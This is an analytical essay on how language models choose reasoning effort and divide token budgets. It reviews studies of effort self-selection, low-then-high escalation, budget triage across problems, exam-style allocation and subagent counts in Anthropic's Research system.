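When a model succeeds at high effort, the user knows that the task is done but not whether low effort would have been enough. Economists use the term "credence good" for something whose buyer can't judge, even afterwards, how much was needed. After a car repair, for example, the driver can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part. Sun and colleagues argue that reasoning effort is a credence good, and that hidden reasoning makes the problem worse because users can't inspect what they bought.

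A user can rerun the task at another effort level, but that costs money and a single comparison reveals little. In *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026), three runs of Opus 5.5 on the same particle-physics analysis at the default effort scored from 8% to 89% of an expert's result. The averages at medium, high and max effort were 36%, 49% and 38%, but three runs per level are too few to tell these apart. Low effort was clearly worse, and max effort cost $69 per run, compared with $34 at the default.

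Comparing effort levels reliably takes many tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 60% to 70%, a developer would need to run about 350 tasks at each level, or fewer if they used the same tasks for both. That is practical for a company that handles thousands of similar requests, but not for a person with one unusual job.

It can be unclear what an effort setting does. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) compared requests to Claude Sonnet 5 that asked for high effort with requests that left the setting out. The two should have been equivalent, because Anthropic's documentation gives high as the default. In 150 calls of each kind on AIME problems, the explicit requests cost an average of 8.0 cents and the others 7.0 cents, a gap that chance would not easily explain. The explicit requests produced 139 correct answers and the others 137. Moon always sent the explicit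 request first, so the order may have contributed to the difference in cost.

Sun and colleagues want providers to make reasoning charges verifiable and to specify what each effort level controls. That would help customers confirm that they got the reasoning they paid for, but they still wouldn't know whether they had needed it.

### How the models chose

Even if users can't learn which effort level to choose, the model might be able to predict it. For each task, Sun and colleagues described the setting to the model, explained how the result would be judged, and listed the available levels. They warned it that longer thinking takes more time and money, and that more thinking often makes the difference on hard tasks but "buys nothing" on easy ones. The model then saw the task description and had to name the lowest level it predicted would solve the task, without attempting the task or explaining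 its choice.

Each model made this choice at low effort, except GLM-5.2, which used high effort. This kept the overhead small, and Sun and colleagues paid $44 for about 12,000 choices, or 0.4 cents each. The models' failure therefore wasn't due to the expense of deciding, which Horvitz and Breese had worried about. The models may have chosen badly partly because they had so little opportunity to think about the choice.

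On Terminal-Bench, where seven of the eight models took part, models that chose their own effort level did not consistently do better than random allocation on success or cost. Sun and colleagues show most of these results as charts and give exact figures for only one case, Kimi K3 on the original version of SWE-Bench Pro.

| Policy for Kimi K3 | Tasks solved, of 44 |
|---|---|
| Always low | 29 |
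| Always high | 35 |
| Always max | 41 |
| Random allocation | 35 |
| Self-selection | 35 |

Letting models choose their own effort level cost 3.1% less than assigning levels at random, a very small saving, including the cost of choosing. Always using high effort would have solved just as many tasks without requiring a choice.

An oracle would have solved at least the 41 tasks that max effort solved, at lower cost wherever a cheaper level also worked. That leaves a gap of at least six tasks. However, Sun and colleagues' oracle picks the cheapest successful run after seeing all the results, so it also benefits from luck. If a task has a 50% chance of success at each of Kimi's three levels, at least one of the three runs succeeds 87.5% of the time. A model choosing in advance gets one run and succeeds half the time, whichever level it picks. Better choices therefore can't close the whole gap.

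The result also depends on the random baseline. Random allocation's 35 tasks are exactly the average of Kimi's three fixed levels, which suggests that it used each level equally often. *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (2026) recommends a stricter comparison, in which the random policy uses each option as often as the policy under test. Otherwise a model that prefers low effort levels can appear to choose well. The stricter test would show whether the models matched levels to the right tasks, and it could make their small saving look better or worse.

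A better prompt might have led to better choices too. Sun and colleagues tested only one, which gave no prices and didn't say how much a success was worth, so the models couldn't weigh a higher chance of success against the extra cost. It also gave no guidance for hopeless tasks, where low effort is best because it costs the least. And it told the models to pick the lowest sufficient level, which can lead them to pick one that is too low because they tend to overestimate their chances of success.

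Two tests of similar decisions make it less likely that the wording explains everything. In *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026), Qwen3 models judged other models' answers and first decided whether to use reasoning. They chose reasoning nearly every time, so they saved almost no compute. *Select-then-Solve* (2026) had models choose among several ways of solving a problem, such as answering directly or using tools. GPT-5 did better when it chose the method than when it always answered directly, but Qwen3-Max and a smaller Qwen3 model did much worse when they chose. Each model heavily favoured one method. GPT-5's gain suggests that stronger models may choose better, and all the models tested are older than the best ones now available.

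Sun and colleagues also didn't let a model revise its chosen effort level as it learned more about the task. Adaptive thinking lets Claude adjust its effort in this way within a level, and *Ares* (2026) describes a small trained model that sets a new level at every step. The poor results from choosing a level up front don't show that either approach would fail.

### Starting low and escalating

In Sun and colleagues' version of escalation after failure, which they call "naïve laddering", the model begins at its lowest reasoning level. If the result fails the benchmark's own check, the model starts over at its highest level, and the user pays for both attempts.

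The median saving across the eight models, compared with always using the highest effort level, was 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, escalation saved money for only four of the eight models.

| Model, on Terminal-Bench | Change in the bill | Change including waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | −30.5% | −19.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −17.4% | −26.3% |
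| Claude Sonnet 5 | −8.7% | −18.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | −4.8% | −19.5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | +8.2% | −5.1% |
| Inkling | +11.5% | +7.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | +38.8% | +20.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +88.3% | +54.2% |

All eight models solved more Terminal-Bench tasks this way. GPT-5.6-sol's success rate rose from 83.0% to 88.6%, Claude Sonnet 5's from 76.1% to 83.0% and Kimi K3's from 73.0% to 84.3%.

These gains are less impressive than they look. Sun and colleagues reconstructed the policy from runs they already had instead of running it live. They counted a task as solved if either the low-effort run or the top-effort run solved it, so escalation could never do worse than the top level alone. The success rates show how much a second chance helped, but the main uncertainty was about cost.

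The highest effort level also wasn't always the best fixed setting. Kimi K3 solved 65 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks at max effort but 72 at high effort. With escalation, it solved 75, ten more than at max but only three more than at high. GPT-5.6-sol likewise did better at high than at xhigh, and with escalation it solved only two or three more tasks than at high.

Escalation saves money when the low-effort attempts cost less in total than the high-effort runs they make unnecessary. It raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's bill by 88%, so the low-effort attempts must have cost at least 88% as much as running every task at max. GLM-5.2 had a similar problem because its first attempt was already at high effort.

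The last column of the table adds the value of the user's time. Sun and colleagues estimate the full cost of a run as

API cost + w × N / (3600 × r),

where w is an hourly wage of $33.54, the US average, N is the number of tokens the model generates and r is how many it generates per second. For GPT-5.6-sol on the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it always solved, this raises the cost at xhigh from $1.24 to $4.62. The formula assumes that the user does nothing else while waiting, which is too pessimistic for someone who leaves an agent running and gets on with other work. It also leaves out the time that tests and other programs take to run.

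### Testing the second attempt

Escalation might have done well only because it gets two tries. Sun and colleagues tested this on DeepSWE by comparing three policies, each with one retry after a failure. The last column below, calculated from their results, gives the price of each additional task solved when both attempts use the top effort level instead of only the second.

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then top | Top, then top | Price of each extra success |
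|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 | $9 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 | $73 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 | $127 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7%, $4.78 | 57.5%, $5.50 | 61.5%, $6.14 | $16 |

(The top level here is xhigh, or max for GLM-5.2, whose "low" is high.)

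For every model, escalating solved more tasks than two low-effort attempts, so the higher level helped beyond providing a second attempt. But two attempts at the top level solved the most. Whether they are worth the cost depends on the model and the value of a solution. With GPT-5.6-luna, low effort almost never works on these tasks, and skipping it costs only 87 cents per extra success. With GPT-5.6-sol, starting at xhigh makes sense only if a solved task is worth more than about $73.

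The differences between models are far larger than the differences between policies. Two attempts by GPT-5.6-luna at xhigh solved more tasks than two by Claude Sonnet 5, at about a fortieth of the cost. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) found a similar gap on scientific tasks involving faulty physics. Raising the effort helped Claude Opus make the necessary corrections, but it took 14 to 23 times as many output tokens to match GPT-6 Astra at its default setting. Users who adjust the effort level but choose the wrong model may therefore miss most of the available savings.

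Sun and colleagues didn't give models a second attempt after they chose an effort level and failed. Letting them see the failure and choose again would allow a fairer comparison with escalation than a single blind choice does.

### When the check is imperfect

Escalation also benefited from the benchmark's check, which provided information that most users don't have. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol failed about 20 tasks at low effort, and the xhigh retry solved about ten of them. If a weaker check had wrongly accepted half of the failures, and these were as easy to fix as the rest, escalation would have solved about five fewer tasks, or 73 in total, the same number as running everything at xhigh. A check that wrongly rejects good work makes the user pay for an expensive retry that wasn't needed.

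Workloft, a small company, tried escalation after reading the paper. *Low-effort-first reasoning* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes a test on 17 routine tasks with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model started each task at low effort and moved up to medium and then high whenever an automatic check failed. This solved the same 16 tasks as always using high effort and cost 29% less. But always using low effort also solved 16 tasks and cost 43% less than always using high effort, so escalation had no advantage over it. Only one task triggered escalation, and the model failed it at all three levels, each of which added to the cost.

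Tasks this easy can't show much about the value of effort. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports that Opus 5 likewise got full marks at all five effort levels on two programming projects, and warns against concluding that effort doesn't matter.

*Reasoning effort only matters without tests*, a small experiment by the software vendor Latitude, points to a difficulty for escalation. When a coding agent could run tests as it worked, it solved all 18 tasks at every effort level, and max effort cost 1.9 times as much as low. When it couldn't run tests, it solved none of 13 tasks at low or medium effort, one at high, three at xhigh and eight at max. If this holds more widely, extra effort is most useful where checks are missing, but escalation needs a check to work. Escalation would then be most valuable when the user has a check that the agent can't run itself,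 such as a slow test suite that runs overnight.

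## Dividing one token budget among several problems

Sun and colleagues had models choose an effort level for one task at a time, so a wasteful choice on one task didn't reduce the tokens available for the others. In practice, tasks often share a limit. A programmer may give an agent a list of bugs and a single subscription allowance, or a company may set a hard cap for a whole job. The agent then can't use the tokens it spends on one bug for the rest, so a bug that is worth fixing on its own may not be worth fixing if it means leaving two others unfixed.

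For a single task, the cost of extra effort comes from the provider's price list. Under a shared budget, it depends on what the same tokens could achieve elsewhere. In the symbols of the earlier decision rule, with a subscript i for each problem, costs counted in tokens and a total budget of B, the aim is to maximise

Σ Vᵢ·pᵢ(eᵢ), while keeping Σ cᵢ(eᵢ) ≤ B.

When several problems share a token budget, a model can't tell whether to keep working on one unless it has some idea of how hard the others are. Models are poor at predicting their success and token use even on a single task, and with a shared budget, misjudging one problem also leaves the wrong number of tokens for the others.

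### A knapsack with four problems

Mathematicians call this the knapsack problem, after the task of packing the most valuable set of items into a bag with a weight limit. Here the weight is tokens and the value is points. Suppose a model has 10,000 tokens for four problems.

| Problem | Points | Tokens the model would use | Would it succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7,000 | No |
| B | 4 | 3,000 | Yes |
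| C | 5 | 4,000 | Yes |
| D | 7 | 6,000 | Yes |

The best plan is to solve C and D, which uses the whole budget and earns 12 points. A model that works in the order given spends 7,000 tokens on A without earning any points, solves B for 4 points and runs out. A more sensible rule is to skip A and start with the problems that earn the most points per token. A model following this rule solves B and then C for a total of 9 points, but the remaining 3,000 tokens are too few for D.

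With the full table, a computer can immediately find the best of the 16 combinations by trying them all. A model is given only the problems and their points, so it has to guess the last two columns. It may also do the arithmetic less accurately when the allocation problem doesn't look like a textbook exercise. *ZEBRA* (2026) cites a benchmark by Duchnowski and Pavlick on which models solved textbook versions of such problems more accurately than versions in everyday wording.

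### How TRIAGE scores a plan

In *TRIAGE*, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026) tested whether models can make these guesses before starting work. They ran 20 models, ten of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 30 configurations. The problems came from competition mathematics, graduate-level science, programming and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields.

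Each model first attempted every problem once, in a separate session, and the researchers recorded whether it succeeded and how many tokens it used. The model then received a pool of about 30 problems and a token budget, which in the main test was half the tokens it had used on those problems in its first attempts. It had to list the problems it would attempt, in order, with a number of tokens for each. Tokens used for planning did not count against the budget. The researchers did not have the model carry out the plan, but used the recorded attempts to calculate what it would have scored under two different rules.

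Under the advisory rule, each problem uses as many tokens as it did in the recorded attempt, whatever the plan allocated. Scoring stops at the first problem that no longer fits in the budget. Under the binding rule, each problem uses its full allocation, and its points count only if that allocation is at least as large as the number of tokens used in the recorded attempt.

Triage efficiency puts the result on a scale from random order to the oracle:

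(V − V_random) / (V_oracle − V_random),

where V is what the plan earns, V_random is the average for attempting all the problems in random order, and V_oracle is the most anyone could earn with full knowledge of the recorded attempts. Random order scores 0 and the oracle scores 1. A negative score means that the plan did worse than shuffling the list.

In the four-problem example, random order earns an average of 7 points, so the scale runs from 7 to 12.

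| Plan, under the advisory rule | Points | Triage efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 4 | −0.6 |
| B, C, D (most points per token first) | 9 | 0.4 |
| D, B | 11 | 0.8 |
| D, C | 12 | 1 |
| Only A | 0 | −1.4 |

Al Nazi and Roy Dipta made every problem worth one point so that the points wouldn't reveal which problems were hard. This also simplifies the ideal plan, in which the model skips the problems it would fail and does the rest in order of token use, starting with the lowest. A low score therefore comes from poor predictions of success and token use, not from the difficulty of solving the knapsack problem.

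### Plans that were barely better than random order

When the models had half the tokens they needed, their average efficiency was 0.10 under the advisory rule and −0.60 under the binding rule. The advisory score was higher in 118 of 120 comparisons.

Scores varied widely around the average of 0.10. In one round of plans, GLM 5.1 with extended reasoning scored 0.93 on the programming problems, close to the oracle, but 0.32 on Humanity's Last Exam. Some of the Qwen3 models scored below −0.9 on programming. No configuration was best on all four sets of problems. Extended reasoning usually helped a model solve more problems, but it didn't consistently improve the model's plans.

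The models also left out problems they could solve. In another test, the budget covered every recorded attempt in full, so a plan that listed all the problems in any order would have earned every available point under the advisory rule. The models' plans missed an average of 29% of those points, all because they left problems out.

The models were not much better at recognising unanswerable problems. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta replaced between a quarter and all of the problems in some science pools with questions that nobody could answer from the information given. The models assigned an average of 51% of their planned tokens to these questions, compared with about 62% if they had spread tokens evenly over every problem. Extended reasoning did help, raising the share of unanswerable questions left out from 26% to 47% across the ten models tested with and without it.

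### Is the binding rule too harsh?

Suppose a model picks the best plan in the four-problem example but allocates 5,900 tokens to D and 3,900 to C. Under the advisory rule, it earns 12 points. Under the binding rule, both allocations are 100 tokens too small, so the model earns nothing and still uses 9,800 tokens. A total error of 200 tokens lowers its efficiency from 1 to −1.4.

Guessing slightly too high can also lower efficiency. If the model allocates 6,100 tokens to D, the remaining 3,900 are too few for C, and efficiency drops to 0. A safer choice is D and B, the second-best pair, with a 10% margin for each. That uses 9,900 tokens and scores 0.8.

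The prompt made such errors more likely. Models had to estimate the tokens each problem would need and keep the total within the budget, but the prompt didn't mention that a problem with too small an allocation would earn nothing, so they had no obvious reason to add a margin. The comparison with random order is also uneven, because Al Nazi and Roy Dipta calculated the random baseline under the advisory rule in both cases. Under the binding rule, the model's score therefore depends on how well it estimates each problem's token use, while the random baseline doesn't depend on any estimates.

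But most of the models' errors were far larger than those in the example. The models allocated too few tokens to 80% of the problems they chose, typically only a quarter of the recorded token use. When the researchers had models repeat the same problems, token use varied by about 13%. Few of the low allocations would have counted as sufficient even if shortfalls of that size had been allowed.

The researchers also rescored the plans with different allocations, keeping the chosen problems, their order and the total budget the same.

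| Allocation of tokens | Rule | Average efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | Advisory | 0.21 |
| The model's own | Binding | −0.57 |
| Equal share for each chosen problem | Binding | −0.13 |
| Recorded cost plus 20% | Binding | 0.12 |

(These averages differ a little from the main ones because they cover one round of plans and leave out empty ones.)

Setting each problem's allocation to its recorded token use plus a margin recovered 89% of the gap between the two rules. No model could do this in advance, but the result confirms that the plans failed under the binding rule mainly because of their allocations. An equal split recovered 57% of the gap without any knowledge of the problems, so the models would have done better to divide the budget equally than to estimate each problem's token use.

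The harshness of the rule therefore explains some of the drop, but probably less than half. The equal split closes 0.44 of the 0.78 gap under the same rule. The other 0.34 is harder to attribute to the models, since anyone who doesn't know the exact costs would lose some of it.

The models' plans missed 50% of the oracle's points under the advisory rule and 88% under the binding rule. Together with the two average efficiencies, these figures imply that a plan earning nothing would score roughly −0.8. The average of −0.60 therefore means only that the plans earned very little.

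### Failures on problems the models had already solved

Poor allocations might matter less if the models didn't also waste tokens on problems they can't solve. To test this, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta built pools containing only problems the model had solved in its recorded attempts, and asked ten configurations for new plans with half the tokens those problems needed. Binding efficiency was negative in 66 of the 71 pools, with a median of −1.69. The models gave too few tokens to 79% of the problems they chose, so they underestimated how many tokens they needed even for problems well within their ability.

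The same configurations had a median of −0.92 on ordinary pools, but the lower median here doesn't mean that they planned worse. When every problem is solvable, random order does well and the gap between it and the oracle shrinks, so the same shortfall from random order gives a lower score. If we remove problem A from the four-problem example and again set the budget to half the tokens needed for the remaining problems, a plan that earns nothing scores −3.2 instead of −1.4.

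In these pools, the models put the problem that needed fewer tokens ahead of the other 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. As with their forecasts for single tasks, their rankings were somewhat better than guessing, but their absolute estimates were far off.

A recorded attempt is also an imperfect guide to what a model would do with a smaller allocation, because the model might write less. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta tested this with three models, telling each one to solve its chosen problems within its own allocations. GLM 5.1's success rate on the mathematics problems rose from 10% to 61%, and all three models solved slightly more problems overall, though some of the gain may be due to the fresh attempt. But Gemini 2.5 Flash kept to its allocation only 37% of the time, GLM 5.1 16% and Kimi K2.5 6%, so a hard cap would have cut off most of their answers.

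### Sitting an exam under one budget

A model with a list of problems can divide its budget as it works rather than plan in advance, moving on when a question is taking too long. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) let seven models do this. Each model saw a whole mathematics exam at once, with the points for each question and a total budget of reasoning tokens. It could answer the questions in any order, skip some and come back to others, with the goal of earning as many points as possible. After reasoning, it wrote out its answers in a separate step that didn't count towards the budget.

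The researchers made 150 exams, 50 each with 5, 10 and 20 questions. They reused questions in different orders and with different point values to tell whether a model was responding to a question's position, difficulty or value. They tested seven models. Five were fairly small models that anyone can download, from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families, and the other two were preview versions of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro.

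To see how a model divided its effort, Fan and colleagues split its reasoning at labels such as "Q3" and counted everything up to the next label as work on that question. This is approximate, because a passage that compares two questions, or returns to one without naming it, can be counted under the wrong label. Models also often began by listing every question, so the researchers counted a question as attempted only if it had at least 200 tokens or came up in at least two separate passages. Dropping that condition changed the correlation between question position and order of work only from 0.69 to 0.70, so the main result doesn't depend on it.

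The table gives average correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The correlation for position controls for difficulty, and vice versa.

| Relationship | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of work and position in the exam | +0.68 | +0.66 | +0.69 |
| Tokens and position | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Tokens and difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
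| Tokens and points | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |
| Order of work and points | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.07 |

The models mostly worked through the exam from top to bottom, with an average correlation of +0.68 between a question's position and the order in which they worked on it. Later questions got fewer tokens, especially in long exams. The downloadable models attempted 80% of the questions in a five-question exam but 40% in a 20-question one. DeepSeek-V4 Flash attempted between four and five questions in the longest exams, about as many as in exams half as long.

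The models spent more tokens on harder questions, but this tendency weakened as the exams got longer. Fan and colleagues take this to mean that the models were reacting to difficulty rather than planning for it. Once a model had started a hard question, it kept going for as long as the budget allowed.

More surprisingly, the points made almost no difference. To avoid a hopeless question, a model has to predict its own failure, but to favor valuable questions, it only has to read the points written next to each one. Suppose a model has enough tokens for four of 20 equally hard questions, each randomly worth between 1 and 15 points. Answering the first four earns an average of 8 points per question, while answering the four most valuable earns nearly 14.

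### Whether the models reached the right questions

Answering the questions in order does no harm if the budget covers all of them or if the best ones come first. Fan and colleagues therefore estimated each question's value to each model by having the model answer it separately with up to 40,960 tokens, then dividing the question's points by the tokens used. They assigned a value of zero to questions the model still got wrong.

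In ten-question exams with random points, the questions the models attempted overlapped 59% with the most worthwhile ones, exactly what chance would produce, and 76% with the earliest ones. The models spent 32% of their tokens on questions they had failed even with the much larger budget. Picking the most worthwhile questions by this measure doesn't always give the best combination, as problem B shows in the knapsack example, but a model that chose well should still have beaten chance.

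Working in the printed order did the clearest harm in exams where the easiest questions carried the most points. If those questions came first, working from top to bottom was close to ideal. When the order was reversed, the two DeepSeek-V4 models still worked mostly from the top and lost an average of 16 to 19 percentage points. Most of the downloadable models lost little or nothing, and Qwen3-32B even tended to work from the bottom up in these exams.

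Asking models to plan made them spread their tokens more evenly, but it didn't help them direct tokens to the questions worth more points. Fan and colleagues told the models that questions differed in difficulty and that they should plan their token use wisely. In 20-question exams, this raised the share of questions that the downloadable models attempted from 40% to 54%. But the correlation between a question's position in the exam and the order in which the models worked on it fell only from 0.64 to 0.60, and the correlation between tokens and points fell from 0.16 to 0.08. DeepSeek-V4 Pro followed the printed order more closely than it had without the prompt. Telling the models that they could skip questions raised the share attempted by less, and telling them to recheck answers didn't raise it.

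### An equal split as the alternative

Fan and colleagues also compared the exam with a fixed policy that gives each question an equal share of the budget and has the model answer each one separately.

| Questions | Models that scored higher in the exam | Average advantage of the exam |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 of 7 | +2.6 points |
| 10 | 3 of 7 | −0.4 points |
| 20 | 0 of 7 | −5.0 points |

(The advantage is in percentage points of the total score.)

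In short exams, models did slightly better when they divided the budget themselves, perhaps because they could finish a few questions properly. In long exams, every model did worse this way than with the equal split. However, models given the equal split also had the advantage of never having to work on several questions in the same text.

Putting several problems in one prompt can by itself lower accuracy. *REST* (Pan, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested this by telling models to answer the problems in such a prompt one by one. DeepSeek-R1 solved 82% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition when it got them separately, but 52% when two to five of them shared a prompt. Quadrupling the limit on the answer's length made almost no difference, so a shortage of tokens wasn't the main cause. Some of the five-point loss in Fan and colleagues' long exams could therefore come from interference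 between questions rather than poor allocation, though interference can't explain why the models ignored the questions' point values.

The same pattern appeared when Fan and colleagues had four of the models predict the output of short programs. The budget was 3,000 tokens, roughly enough for three questions, and the correlation between a question's position and the order in which the models worked on it was 0.99. They report the size of the budget only for this version, so it is hard to say how restrictive the budget was on the mathematics exams.

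### Planning in advance or deciding along the way

A model that works through a randomly ordered exam from top to bottom is following a random order, which scores 0 in TRIAGE. The exam models came fairly close to this. The models in TRIAGE had to think about the whole list before starting, but they scored only 0.10 under the advisory rule. Planning first therefore doesn't help much if the model's estimates are poor.

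TRIAGE isolates the model's judgement before work begins. Each problem has its own session, so the problems can't interfere with each other, and the researchers know exactly how many tokens each attempt used. But the model can't correct a bad plan, and the results depend on a single recorded attempt per problem. When the researchers repeated the attempts, a model got the same result all three times on only 83% of the problems. The exam is closer to how an agent works through a list, because the model can learn that a question is harder than it looked. But all the work happens in one stretch of text, so researchers can't fully separate the effects of a bad decision from those of interference between questions, or of the model losing track of how much it has written.

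Revising a plan partway through also uses tokens. In a small test, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta told three models the result of each attempt and let them change the rest of the plan. On average, the revisions used three times as many tokens as solving the problems. Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 solved more problems than with a fixed plan, while Gemini 2.5 Flash solved fewer. With only two pools per model, the test is weak evidence on whether replanning improves results, but the overhead is large enough that a real system would have to count it.

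Agents can also waste a budget by being too cautious. *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes programming contests in which agents spent a fixed credit on tokens, tests and hints. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted many problems and got more of them wrong, while GPT-5-Codex attempted only those it was confident about and came second in all four contests. In the hardest contest, Gemini averaged 14.6 points and GPT-5-Codex 3.0. Zhou and colleagues blame GPT-5-Codex's strategy because it occasionally scored as high as 29, about twice what the top agents usually got. A few lucky runs could also explain that peak, but the models in TRIAGE likewise skipped problems they could have solved.

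### Newer models and a simple rule

All the models in TRIAGE and the exam are either small or well behind the best ones now available. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model had to solve six problems within one budget, set at 20% or 80% of the tokens it used on such sets without a limit. The paper compared each model's score with that of an oracle given the model's success rate on each problem, when attempting it alone, at various budgets.

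Without tools, all six models in the main comparison fell short of the oracle at both budgets, by an average of 1.16 problems out of six. They were also less accurate on the sixth problem than on the first, although the order was random. With the tighter budget, the models used between 21% and 53% of their output on the first problem, compared with an even share of 17%. The tendency to work through problems from top to bottom therefore isn't limited to the models that Fan and colleagues tested.

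An equal split would have beaten at least three of the six models at the looser budget. This comparison favors the equal split, because it counts a problem as solved if any of 25 attempts succeeded within a sixth of the budget. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 also ran with thinking switched off, so they had little reasoning to allocate. GPT-5.5's looser budget was 913 tokens for six mathematics problems.

The models did better with tools, where the budget limited the number of commands they could run. Opus 4.8 came within 4% of the oracle in mathematics at the looser budget and within 11% in programming. But the text it wrote between commands did not count toward the budget, which made this a much easier test. Agents also got a running count of their remaining commands, yet many never changed their strategy in response to what they learned. In one programming run, DeepSeek-Chat had ten commands for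 six problems and used all ten trying to repair its program for one problem, but the program still failed. In separate attempts, it had solved four of the other problems with two commands each.

A written rule can prevent this mistake. For three of the models, Wang and colleagues blocked the agent from running a second command on any problem until it had run one on each of the others. The table gives the average number of programming problems solved, out of six, at the tighter budget.

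| Model | Own choice | One command on each problem first | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.60 | 4.10 | 4.90 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.02 | 2.92 | 3.90 |
| Hy-3 | 1.00 | 1.56 | 3.00 |

For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the rule closed about two thirds of the gap to the oracle. In mathematics and abstract reasoning, it helped in only two of six cases, and Hy-3's score in abstract reasoning fell from 1.22 to 0.48. The researchers think the rule works better for programming because a quick test shows which problems are worth more effort. Budget size may matter just as much, since the agents had seven or eight commands for programming, enough to try every problem once, but only two or three for the other subjects, which was too few.

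Where the rule worked, the agent still had to decide what to do after its first look at each problem, but by then it had some evidence. Wang and colleagues suggest training models to make these decisions themselves. *ROI-Reasoning* (2026) describes one attempt to train a model to solve or skip each problem under a shared budget.

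## How many subagents a lead model starts

A lead model with several problems can give each one to a subagent with a fresh context instead of working through them all in one conversation. This removes the interference between questions that may have hurt models in the long exams. But the lead model then has to decide how many subagents to start, and an early system from Anthropic was bad at this.

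### Anthropic's rules for its Research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes Claude's Research feature, which searches the web and a user's files to answer long questions. The lead model reads its subagents' reports, then decides whether to start more. Early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query. They also searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, and their subagents distracted each other with too many updates.

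Anthropic's engineers found that agents "struggle to judge appropriate effort for different tasks", so they wrote rules into the lead model's prompt.

| Type of query | Agents | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fact-finding | 1 | 3–10 |
| Direct comparison | 2–4 subagents | 10–15 each |
| Complex research | More than 10 subagents | No number given |

The lead model still decides which type of query it has, and these rules don't limit the number of subagents for complex research. Another part of the prompt, which Willison (2025) quotes, gives three subagents at a time as typical for any query that isn't straightforward.

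Anthropic says the rules prevented overspending on simple queries but gives no figures from before and after. Its main result compares using subagents with using none. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead model and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on an internal research test. This is a relative gain, equivalent to going from 40 points to 76, for example. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and never found the answer, while the lead model succeeded by splitting the search among subagents.

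The gain required many more tokens. Anthropic's single agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. People may have given the multi-agent systems harder questions, which would explain some of the difference.

Anthropic didn't say whether the single agent had the same token budget, so the 90.2% gain may come largely from spending more tokens. The company wrote that multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". On BrowseComp, the test of web research, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores. Still, a single agent can't always use a bigger budget well, because everything it reads has to fit into one context.

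### What each extra subagent adds

Every subagent needs a brief, and a short one can waste more compute than it saves. Anthropic at first let the lead model write instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then studied the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's research on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic now wants each brief to include an objective, a format for the answer, advice on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

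Dividing a task without overlap gets harder as the number of subagents grows. Five subagents form ten pairs whose work could overlap, and 50 form 1,225. Each handover is also a chance for a misunderstanding. If 3% of briefs go wrong, independently of each other, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 14% with five subagents and 78% with 50.

Whether several agents cost more than one depends on how well the job divides. Suppose a user wants one fact about each of 50 companies, and each fact takes one search. Each search adds 4,000 tokens to the conversation and needs 200 tokens of output. All the agents run on Sonnet 5.5 at the prices given earlier, and each starts with 10,000 tokens of standing instructions. The finished table takes 2,000 tokens. If the lead model uses five subagents, it gives each one ten companies, and each brief and each report takes 500 tokens.

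| Job | One agent | Lead model and five subagents |
|---|---|---|
| 50 companies, with no overlap | $1.73 | $1.13 |
| 50 companies, but each subagent makes twice as many searches | $1.73 | $2.41 |
| One fact about one company, which all five look up | $0.04 | $0.29 |

When a task divides cleanly, five subagents are cheaper and faster than a single agent. The single agent spends $1.08 on rereading its growing conversation, while the subagents spend only about 29 cents because their conversations are short. They also finish in about a quarter of the time, if every step takes equally long. But if vague briefs double the number of searches, the saving disappears. When the task is to find a single fact, the extra agents add nothing except perhaps a second opinion, and 50 of them would cost $2.67, about 65 times as much as one agent.

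### What Anthropic advises now

Anthropic's guides for its newer models no longer say how many subagents to use. *Prompting Claude Fable 5* reports that Fable 5 starts parallel subagents more readily than earlier models and manages them more reliably. It advises developers to use subagents often and to explain when to delegate. Its sample instruction tells the model to delegate independent subtasks and keep working while the subagents run, which leaves the number to the model.

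The guide also warns that instructions written for older models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can make its work worse. This fits the Claude Code team's preference for judgement over rules. However, Anthropic gives no test comparing Fable 5's own choice of how many subagents to start with the 2025 rules on the same queries. A model that starts subagents more readily may be better at recognising when they help, or it may start more of them whether or not they help.

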